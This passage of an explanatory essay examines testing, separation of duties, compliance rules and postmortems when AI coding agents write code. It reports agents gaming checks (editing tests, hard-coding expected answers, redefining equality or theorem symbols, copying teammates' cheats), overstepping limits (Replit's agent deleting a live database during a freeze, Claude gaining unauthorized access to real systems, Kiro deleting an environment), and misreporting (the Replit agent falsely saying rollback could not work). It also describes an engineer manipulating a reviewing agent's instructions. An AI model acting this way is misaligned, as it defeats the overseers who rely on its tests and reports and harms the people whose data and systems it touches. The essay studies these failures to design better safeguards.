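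The tests seldom rejected valid changes. METR also showed the maintainers some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution among them for only one issue. But an OpenAI audit of the same benchmark, which Bhati summarizes, found serious problems in the tests or task description for 59.4 percent of 138 tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve. Selecting tasks the model had trouble with was likely to turn up more bad tests than usual.

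METR's result does not settle whether tests work worse on agents' code than on people's. Maintainers accepted a larger share of the human-written changes, but the human authors had usually revised their work after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the agents' problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

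More recent results are weighted scores rather than merge rates. For FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own repositories, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, set harder tasks in October in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent. FrontierCode's criteria illustrate what a narrow test misses. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and a neighboring part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both, but a test for the reported bug passes even if the agent leaves the second one in place.

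### Passing the test without doing the task

The tax agent made an honest mistake, but an agent may also try to pass the test rather than do the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One possible reason is how companies train the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, has driven gains in coding because programs can check the solutions automatically. Such training could also teach a model to satisfy the checker without solving the problem.

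*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the written task, then measured how often AI models cheated to pass them. The researchers told the models to follow the task, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was flawed. No solution that followed the task could pass, so every pass was a cheat. With one expected value altered, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real repositories and 2.9 percent of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

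Impossible tests are unusual, so these rates do not carry over to everyday work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tests that a correct program could pass. They gave agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel, with one set of tests to work with and another that the agents never saw. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them, as the written task required. The measure was:

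gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines, though the gap was only loosely related to program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that tried to build the whole system but failed to make its parts work together would show the same gap, and a developer who sees only the test report could not tell this honest failure from deliberate cheating. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored answers to the visible tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a subtler case from a real project, in which an agent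 shaped the logic of a date library around the settings that the visible tests happened to use.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a problem from ImpossibleBench with one wrong answer in its tests, and a rule against tailoring code to the tests. It could follow the rule by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a file of teammates' earlier submissions, usually labeled accepted or rejected.

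| What agents running GPT-5.6 Luna could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on gates, because 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat, even though the AI reviewer approved only 1 of the 172 cheats.

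Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy their teammates' cheats. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and it also shows them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. There is good evidence for the permission explanation. Among agents with no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. The second explanation would account for agents copying even rejected cheats.

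Vaid changed what otherwise identical agents saw, so the experiments show that seeing an example of cheating can cause an agent to cheat. They do not measure how common this is in ordinary development, where most tests have an honest solution, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

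The cheating did not always continue on the next problem. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread between neighbors on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

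*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found a weaker influence from peers. In teams without monitoring, 70 percent of agents cheated alongside a deviant peer, 64.3 percent alongside a silent one and 59 percent alongside an honest one. It found no clear evidence that cheating spread among the other agents, but they posted too few messages for the test to reveal much. The GPT agents submitted their work as soon as it passed the tests and never read the peer's message. Vaid's agents saw working code in a shared file, which may influence agents more than a message does.

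A shared repository resembles Vaid's file in that agents read existing code before they change it, and all of that code was accepted at some point. If someone merges a special case that exists only to satisfy a bad test, later agents may copy it. It would therefore make sense to remove such code when a reviewer finds it, and to keep rejected attempts out of what agents read. Vaid did not test whether hiding rejected work stops the spread.

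### What agents add to testing

Agents also make thorough testing less work. Meta built a system that generates tests and keeps only those that build, pass reliably and increase coverage (the share of the code that tests run). In a trial on Instagram's code, Bhati reports, 57 percent of the generated tests passed reliably and 25 percent increased coverage. In wider use, engineers accepted 73 percent of the system's recommendations. But the filter discards tests that expose existing bugs, because those tests fail on the existing code. The remaining tests are useful mainly for catching later changes that break something.

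Fuzzing can find existing bugs by feeding a program many random or malformed inputs and recording any crashes. Someone first has to connect the fuzzer to the code and define what counts as a failure, and agents can do this tedious work. Agents can also search for flaws directly. While Cognition was checking its benchmark tasks, an agent found a security vulnerability in an open-source project's own code, and the company reported it to the maintainers after people had confirmed it.

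A formal proof goes further than tests because it shows that code meets a precise specification for every possible input. Agents can write the long proofs that once made this too expensive for most software. But a proof doesn't show that the specification is right, and the store's agent could have correctly proved that its function rounds the tax on each item. The program that checks the proofs can also accept one it should reject. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that got past such a program by redefining a theorem's symbols so that the theorem became trivially true.

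Fagan's inspectors found fewer errors after two hours, but an automated test works as well on the five-hundredth change of the day as on the first. If a developer adds a test for refunds after an incident, it will check every later change, whether made by a person or an agent. The second premise is therefore sound for faults that a test describes correctly, as long as whoever writes the change cannot tamper with the test or write code just to pass it.

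### Hidden tests and separate authors

An agent can't easily tailor code to a test it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance and kept them from rewriting the tests, though they could still tailor code to particular inputs. An organization can combine the two methods by giving the agent read-only access to some tests and running hidden ones before the merge. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

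Hidden tests lose their value if the agent receives a detailed report after each failure and can keep trying. The organization could report only pass or fail, limit the number of attempts, and replace the tests from time to time.

Letting the agent stop and ask for human help also reduces cheating, but this works only if someone answers the request. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

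Hidden tests won't catch a misreading if the agent that wrote the code also writes the tests, because they will require 24 cents too. A separate author should write them from the original requirement, without seeing the code. Another agent could do this, but it might make the same mistake if it starts from the manager's vague instruction instead of the tax rule. The tests should also accept different correct solutions. OpenAI notes that tests written to validate one particular change can be too strict for this. A test for the store should check what the customer pays, not the name of the function.

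The separate author for the tax change doesn't have to be a programmer. Someone in the accounts department could list ten baskets and the tax the law requires on each, and a developer could turn the list into tests. A basket of three items at $1.05 would expose the mistake.

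## Change management and separation of duties when one party is an agent

Under the third premise of the ordinary-contributor argument, whoever approves a change must be independent of the code's author, as an accountant who writes test cases is. Two colleagues with separate logins usually met that condition. But an agent can have its own login and still do whatever one engineer tells it, so separate logins no longer show that two independent parties took part.

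### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Many companies classify changes to running systems using ITIL, a widely used guide to managing IT services. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as renewing a website's security certificate. Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then reuse it as needed. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as a fix for a store that can't take payments, gets faster approval, and staff often complete the records afterward.

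For normal changes, many companies have a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wants the change. The board typically meets on a schedule, reads each request and decides whether the release can go ahead.

Every class of change leaves a record. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024) is a questionnaire that merchants use to check themselves against the payment card industry's security standard. It requires the change procedure to include a reason for the change, a description of it, a note on its effect on security, documented approval, tests, and a way to return to a secure state if the change fails. For the online store's sales tax change, the record might cite the tax authority's letter, name the approver, link to the test results and identify the earlier version to restore.

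A standing approval is harder to justify when an agent does the work. An employee who renews a certificate follows steps that someone has already approved, but an agent with the same task may choose different steps each time, in which case the company has approved only the goal. The PCI Security Standards Council warned in its September 2025 guidance on AI that AI systems may produce different output from the same input. The company could fix this by having the agent run a script that people have already reviewed, or by limiting the agent's permissions to the approved steps.

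Emergency response is a more promising use. The Council accepts that an AI system may isolate machines or slow network traffic during an attack before anyone authorizes it, though it warns that attackers could exploit these powers to shut a service down. These actions only restrict what a system does. Having an agent write and release new payment code overnight carries a different kind of risk, and the Council's exception does not cover it.

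### Approval boards and failed changes

DORA, a research group that surveys software organizations, reported in 2019 that approval by an outside board or a senior manager was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes, even though an advisory board is independent of the team that wrote the change. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on earlier rounds of the same research. In a passage that Vinta Software reproduces, the book calls outside approval worse than having no approval process at all.

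Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* explains the delay with the example of a board that meets once a week, so a change that took an hour to write may wait 40 working hours. DORA thinks the delay also makes failures more likely, because teams save up their changes and release them in large batches. Board members may also be too far from the code to understand what a change will do.

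These findings are correlations from surveys, and causation could run the other way. DORA notes that organizations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, which would make boards look less effective than they are. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That figure overlaps with the finding about speed, because DORA's performance measures include how often and how quickly an organization delivers.

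DORA's guide to change approval still cites the 2019 report as its evidence, and that report dates from when people wrote nearly all the code. The guide recommends that a colleague review each change during development, supported by automated tests, and that the board shift to coordination and business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier launch. A company therefore can't cite DORA's finding as a reason to drop the colleague's review. The finding compares outsiders with peers who know the code, and it suggests that an approver needs to know the code as well as be independent.

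### A rule from bookkeeping

Separation of duties is older than software. A clerk who can both add suppliers and pay them can invent a company and pay it. If one clerk adds suppliers and another approves payments, a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, who may refuse or tell someone. The second clerk will also notice some honest mistakes, but businesses adopted the rule mainly to prevent fraud.

The same reasoning applies to a programmer who could write and release payroll code alone. DORA describes the usual requirement as approval by someone other than the author, which ensures that "no individual has end-to-end control over a process." The approval does ensure this when the author is human, but it may not when the author is an agent, because an engineer who assigns a task to an agent and then approves the result is someone other than the author and still controls the process from end to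 end.

### One engineer and two agents

Suppose an engineer at the store asks one agent to change how the store handles refunds. A second agent reviews the pull request and finds no problems, and the engineer approves and releases the change. Whether the approval was independent depends on how "independent" is defined.

It could mean that a different account gave the approval. By that meaning the case passes easily, because the record shows different accounts for the author, reviewer and approver. Separate accounts show who did what and let the company shut one off without affecting the others, which is why the Council advises giving AI systems their own credentials. They also help protect against an outsider who steals a single password, unless that password also controls the agents.

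Independence could also mean that a different person, with different interests, gave the approval. Suppose the engineer is stealing, and the change sends refunds rejected by customers' banks to an account the engineer controls. The engineer tells both agents that this is the company's holding account. Either agent may find the account suspicious and object, which is some protection. But the engineer can reword the request or start again with a fresh agent, and nobody else has to find out about the refusal. A colleague who refused would remember it and might tell a manager. Protection against fraud depends on how many people would have to take part, which here is one, no matter how many agents the engineer controls.

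A reviewing agent is a much better safeguard against theft if the engineer doesn't control it. The store's security team could write the agent's instructions, prevent other staff from editing them, and receive a report of every objection. To steal, the engineer would then have to deceive the agent, and a failed attempt would leave the team with evidence. This is still weaker than a second person's approval, because a convincing cover story might work on the agent.

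An agent might also act against the company without anyone asking it to. The Council advises companies to plan for an AI system that becomes a "malicious insider." The engineer is an independent check on such an agent if he or she reads the change. A second agent running the same model is less certain to be independent.

Finally, independence could mean that the approver has a different source of error. Suppose the engineer is honest and the task is the sales tax change. Both agents may misread the manager's vague instruction in the same way, and so may the engineer who passed it on, so three checks can share one misunderstanding. In general:

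share of errors that two reviewers both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20 percent get past both, and the second review adds nothing. Real pairs of reviewers, human or AI, fall in between.

Two people don't necessarily catch more mistakes than a person and an agent. Colleagues who attended the same meeting may share the manager's misunderstanding, while an agent that starts from the tax rule could catch it. A company that wants to catch mistakes should consider what the reviewer knows and how it tends to go wrong, even if the reviewer has no interests of its own. The company needs a reviewer the author can't control to guard against fraud.

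| Who writes and who approves | Separate accounts | People a thief needs | Separate sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes, colleague approves | Yes | Two | Mostly |
| Agent writes, the engineer who assigned the task approves | Yes | One | Partly |
| Agent writes, second agent reviews, the same engineer approves | Yes | One | Partly, and more so if the second agent starts from the tax rule |
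| Agent writes, second agent reviews, a colleague approves | Yes | Two | Mostly, if the colleague reads the change |

### Who must approve, in the words of four rules

Compliance rules were written mostly with human authors in mind, and they differ in how firmly they require a human approver. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers controls over financial reporting at companies listed in the United States. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's data security standard. SLSA's *Source* is part of a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering before it reaches users.

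| Rule | Wording | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | The entity "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" | Left open |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | Management is responsible for "an adequate internal control structure" | Left open for a single change |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1, for manual code review | "individuals other than the originating code author," and then management | Yes |
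| PCI DSS 6.5.1, for every change | "authorized parties" | Left open |
| SLSA, source level 4 | "two or more trusted persons" | Yes, two people |

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 makes the company responsible for approving changes and lets it decide how. The company describes its own controls, and the accountant examines whether they meet the criterion. If the company has written that a second engineer approves every change, a change approved only by an agent is an exception, even though CC8.1 doesn't mention engineers. The company could rewrite the control, but it would have to persuade the accountant that the new one still meets the criterion.

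Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't mention code, but the US audit regulator's standard refers to controls over "program changes, access to programs, and computer operations." On that basis, auditors typically sample changes to a financial system and check that someone other than the developer approved each one and that developers could not release them alone. If the store were a listed company, its sales tax code would probably be included, because it affects how much the company owes the state. The Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify the company's reports personally, though they can delegate the checking of code.

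PCI DSS is looser in that code review may be manual, automated or both, but it is stricter about manual review. The reviewer must be an individual other than the author, and management must also approve. The approving manager can be anyone who is formally accountable for releases and neither wrote nor reviewed the code. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the standard's reason for this extra approval, which is to make the review harder to bypass.

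An engineer might argue that the agent is the "originating code author" and that the engineer who assigned the task therefore qualifies as the reviewer. The wording permits this reading, but the engineer still could not release the change alone, because the manager would be a second person. The gap is larger when a company chooses automated review, because the standard then no longer requires a separate individual. It still requires approval by "authorized parties" and separate roles for development and the live system. Small teams may meet the separation requirement in other ways. The standard gives the example of a developer who uses one account for development and a more limited one for the live system, so in that case one person with two accounts can be enough.

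The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance on AI narrows the gap. It advises against letting AI systems give management-level approval, because they can't take responsibility, and against automating the whole path from writing code to releasing it. An AI system may inform an approval decision and carry it out afterward. A human may give blanket approval if a risk analysis supports it. This is only advice, so an assessor could not fail a merchant solely for ignoring it. The Council sets a firmer limit for assessors. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) states that AI can support their work but cannot take the role of assessor.

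PCI DSS limits application and system accounts to the access they need, and this seems to cover an agent's account. Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, therefore slightly overstates the gap in complaining that the standard does not address agents that submit code. But Revilla is right that the wording does not specify who counts as the author of an agent's change. Malone (2026) reports in *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* that the Council asked for comments on the current version in June, so the question could come up soon.

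SLSA's wording is the clearest. At level 4, two trusted persons must agree to each change, and a trusted person is "a human" whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. An agent doesn't qualify, so its pull request needs two human reviewers, or one if a trusted person submits the agent's code as his or her own. Either way, two people must agree to the final version, so an agent can't make another edit after they approve it.

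SLSA also has an exception for a "trusted robot," which an organization may allow to merge changes that two people have not reviewed, provided that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. One of its examples is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to outside libraries. A coding agent fits this condition badly because one engineer may be unable to alter the agent's software but can change what it does by typing an instruction. The definition also limits trusted robots to "explicitly defined contexts," so an organization might reasonably let an agent apply library updates under the exception but exclude it from the refund code.

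### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub had to settle the question of authorship for Copilot, its AI assistant, which can write and review pull requests. Many projects on GitHub require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge a change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their approval of a Copilot pull request won't count toward that number and that another reviewer must approve it. In an earlier version of the page, this rule applied to the person who had asked Copilot for the work, who could approve the pull request, but whose approval wouldn't count. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the purpose is to ensure "an independent review before merge."

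In effect, GitHub treats whoever assigned the task as the author. A change still involves two people, but the first now asks for the code instead of writing it, and the second still approves it. This protects against fraud about as well as the old arrangement did. It also undercuts the ordinary-contributor argument, because a teammate who suggested an ordinary contributor's change could approve it, while GitHub needed a special rule for agents to keep its normal rule effective.

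The engineer who assigned the task may be the person best able to say whether the agent did what was wanted, but under the rule that engineer's review no longer counts. For a spelling correction on a help page, a second human approval may not be worth the wait. The documented rule is also specific to Copilot. If an engineer runs another company's agent under a separate account, a system that only compares accounts may treat the two as separate contributors and let the engineer approve the agent's work.

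GitHub also requires a person's approval before automated workflows test code that Copilot submits, since those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes Copilot as "treated like an outside contributor." Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive the approval step for faster feedback.

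By default, Copilot reviews pull requests only by leaving comments, which don't count as approval. On September 1, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can turn on an option to count Copilot's approvals toward the required number, and can limit it to certain files. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if the author adds more code afterward, as it would a person's. A few days before the announcement, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full review to pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent.

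Together, these settings could provide a weaker check than either rule suggests. Suppose a project requires one approval and lets Copilot give it. If an engineer asks Copilot for a change, the engineer's approval doesn't count, but Copilot's might, because GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot wrote. If there is none, the project could merge the change with only one person involved, and Copilot's review could easily miss an error for the same reason Copilot made it.

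An engineer can also influence the reviewer. Copilot follows instructions stored with a project's code, such as a list of points to check. According to GitHub, when Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the version of those instructions in the proposed change. This lets a team try out new instructions before adopting them, but the thieving engineer could also add a line describing the holding account as approved. A person would see that line only if they opened the pull request. A project that lets Copilot approve changes should therefore leave the instruction files off the list of files Copilot may approve, so that a person has to read any edit to them.

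### Dropping most human review at Mirage

At least one software company, Mirage, has stopped requiring a person to review most of its code changes. *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, a post on its engineering blog, reports that the number of changes rose 146 percent in a year, adjusted for staff numbers. Mirage rebuilt its architecture, development process and release tools to handle the increase, then found that human review was the remaining obstacle. The post appeared on the forum Hacker News under the title "We don't require human review on most PRs anymore."

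Mirage still has to meet CC8.1, SOC 2's criterion on changes. It takes the criterion to require human review in practice, or at least controls proving that no one can ship a change alone. The second option makes the new process possible, and it seems a fair account of what the criterion leaves open. It is also demanding, because without a colleague's name on each change as proof of approval, the company has to show that no engineer can steer, switch off or bypass the automated reviewer.

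The 146 percent increase is what made review an obstacle at Mirage, so it does not measure what the company gained by dropping review. It also counts only changes and does not show whether more of them failed. The case does show that a company can regard human review of each change as optional under SOC 2. A company would find that harder under PCI DSS if it also wanted to follow the Council's advice, and could not do it at SLSA's level 4.

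Mirage's position is less unusual than the title suggests, since "most" leaves some changes for people to review. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives similar advice on coding agents. It recommends requiring approval before code enters the shared version, but adds that automated checks alone might be enough for many low-risk changes. The store could rely on automated checks for the wording of its help pages and still have a second person review changes to refunds and sales tax, where a dishonest engineer would have something to gain.

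An auditor could test such an arrangement by having one engineer, with ordinary permissions and no help from other people, try to release a harmless line of code in the refund system. The engineer could use any agents the company provides and edit any instructions within reach. If the line reaches customers before anyone else has to act, the company has not separated duties, even if the agents have their own accounts.

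## Blameless postmortems and who answers for an agent's change

Separation of duties can prove that a second person took part in a change, but not that anyone understood it. The fourth premise of the ordinary-contributor argument is that someone can explain a change and answer for it, both before release and after a failure. Answering for a change can mean explaining what happened, fixing the cause, taking the blame or paying for the damage. A developer who writes the code does most of the explaining, helps fix the cause and may take the blame, while the employer usually pays. An agent can help explain and fix, but blame has no consequences for it and it has no money to pay for damage.

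### How the inquiry works

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services reliably, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its effects, the response, the causes and the follow-up work. Typical triggers are data loss or an interruption that users notice. *SRE book notes*, a summary of the chapter, stresses that a team should set these criteria before an incident. That way, starting a postmortem does not accuse anyone.

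Suppose a human developer at the online store rounded the sales tax on each item instead of on the whole purchase, and the store collected too little tax for three weeks. In the postmortem, the team first writes a timeline showing when the manager wrote the request, when the developer opened the pull request, who approved it, and when an accountant noticed the shortfall. The team then looks for contributing causes, and there are usually several. Here the request was vague, the developer wrote both the code and the tests, and nobody from accounting saw either. Finally, the team lists actions, each with an owner, such as having accounting supply the expected totals for any tax change.

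In a blameless postmortem, engineers give a detailed account of what they did, expected and assumed, and the company promises not to punish them for it, as *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* describes. John Allspaw, who then ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the practice well known among software companies with a 2012 essay.

The promise matters because the developer is often the only witness to those assumptions. Perhaps the developer had the tax authority's letter but did not open it, because the last four letters had nothing to do with the code. If the developer feels safe enough to mention this, the store will learn that nobody marks which letters affect the software. A developer who fears a reprimand will leave it out, and the inquiry will blame the vague request. Allspaw warned that punishment makes this worse over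 time, because engineers who see a colleague punished say less. Managers then know less about how people really work, and hidden faults last longer.

### Does anyone remain responsible?

The idea came from research on industrial and aviation accidents. In the 1990s the psychologist James Reason described a "just culture", in which people report mistakes freely but know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. One test is whether an equally qualified colleague in the same position might have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual will prevent little. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker asked who should draw that line, since a manager who draws it after an accident already knows how badly things turned out. The goal of Allspaw's version, quoted in *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*, is to "balance safety and accountability."

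One objection to blameless postmortems is that an inquiry that finds five contributing causes can leave nobody responsible. A careless engineer keeps the job, and customers who lost money see the company investigate and forgive itself. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* warns against a milder version of this problem, in which colleagues become too polite to discuss mistakes at all.

Supporters reply that the engineer still owes a full account and a share of the repair work. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability." PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* likewise recommends investigating how someone made a mistake instead of who made it. This is a good answer for honest mistakes inside a company. It does not cover theft, which supporters generally exclude, and it does nothing for the customers, who still need a refund.

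There is little evidence that blameless postmortems make software more reliable. Google claims in a later workbook that they do, based on its own experience. A fair test would compare similar teams with and without protection from blame. The argument that witnesses speak more freely when they won't be blamed is more convincing, but it depends on the witness having something to lose.

### When an agent wrote the change

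A blameless postmortem's promise not to punish anyone offers nothing to an agent, which has no job or reputation to protect, but the people around it still need that promise. A manager who wrote a vague request and an engineer who approved the agent's change without reading it both have reasons to keep quiet, and they can now easily blame the agent, because it will not object.

When an agent explains its actions after an incident, it generates a new explanation from whatever record it still has, and that explanation can be plausible but wrong. As with a review comment, a lesson from the postmortem affects the agent's next task only if someone changes its instructions, permissions or training.

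| | A developer wrote the change | An agent wrote the change |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The developer's memory, backed by records | Logs, and the person who assigned the task |
| Fixing | The developer and the team | Whoever controls the agent's instructions, permissions or training |
| Taking the blame | The developer, unless there is an amnesty | The people who assigned, approved or supplied the agent |
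| Paying | Usually the employer | Usually the employer, which may have a claim against the supplier |

### Logs and replays in place of testimony

A full transcript of an agent's work is in one respect a better record than a person's memory. It lists the instructions the agent received, the files it read, the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote. *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* describes a journal as a defense against hindsight, which makes an outcome look inevitable once people know it. An agent's transcript can serve the same purpose because it is complete before anyone knows how the task will end. The written reasoning may leave out what actually determined the agent's choice, so the recorded actions are safer evidence than the stated reasons.

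Investigators also have to find the right transcripts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions had described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed and that staff came across in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

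A developer who broke into a company's website would know it, but when an agent does so, there may be nobody who knows. In that case, nobody can warn the companies affected until somebody finds the transcript.

Investigators can also rerun an agent, which they can't do with a person. They restart it from some point in the transcript, change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Anthropic took a transcript from one of the four cases and edited it to give stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it recognized that real harm was now more likely. This counts against the most comfortable explanation, that the model attacked only because it believed the target was fake.

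Repeated runs also show how often a fault occurs. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The store could similarly give its agent the tax task twenty times with the original request and twenty times with "on the total purchase" added. If the mistake disappears from the second set, the wording of the request was an important cause. The store needs the same version of the model for this test, and the vendor may have withdrawn it, so the store's change records should at least name the version.

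The next step is to fix the problem, and most companies can use only some of the methods. The store can rewrite its agent's instructions and cut back its permissions, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Anthropic can do all three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One of the company's first remedies was a program that limits the damage these faults can do, though the faults themselves may remain. According to Anthropic, when the program detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

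### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

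When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also said that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried one, and it worked. The remark about panic resembles testimony, but it gave an inquiry almost nothing to act on, and the same agent also made a false statement that could have led Lemkin to give up on recovering the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not publicly blame Lemkin. Masad wrote that such a deletion should never be possible, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change the code. The agent had lacked access to Replit's own documentation, so the company also set out to make the agent consult it.

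Separating the databases was probably the most valuable of these changes, because it protects the data whatever the agent does or says afterward. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent was technically able to ignore. Organizations have long kept human developers away from live data for similar reasons, so the agent needed an ordinary control that the product did not yet impose.

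### What happened at Amazon

Accounts of AI-caused outages at Amazon tend to conflate several incidents. The largest, in October 2025, spread through the company's cloud business after its database service, DynamoDB, failed. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code. Two automated processes were updating the records that tell other computers where to find DynamoDB. A slow one applied an outdated plan just as the other was deleting old plans, and the service's regional address disappeared. Amazon switched off that automation worldwide while it corrected the fault. Hall argues that people who blame every outage on an AI model will miss the specific mechanism. Blameless postmortems rest on the same reasoning.

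An agent was involved in a smaller incident that December. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their costs, in one region. After the incident, Amazon introduced safeguards including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

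The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can choose a destructive step and an engineer can have given it too much access. But it is strange to end an inquiry at "user error", because investigators in a blameless postmortem would also ask why the engineer had that access and why nothing stopped the deletion. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the user. By requiring peer review, Amazon treated the lack of a second person as part of the cause, which is better evidence of what it learned than the "user error" label.

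In March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this report too, saying that only one of the incidents under review had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. It is unclear whether a sign-off rule ever took effect in the form the newspaper described.

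Such a rule would put a named person behind each change, as the fourth premise requires. It would also single out changes by the tool that produced them, which runs counter to Amazon's current stated policy. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presents a revised guideline for the company's software engineers that puts the outcome above the choice of tools. Under that guideline, an engineer could not excuse a bad change by saying that an agent wrote it. Senior sign-off also has a practical weakness. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that a leading security engineer at Amazon doubts whether human approval stays reliable when people have to give it repeatedly.

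### Claude's actions on real websites

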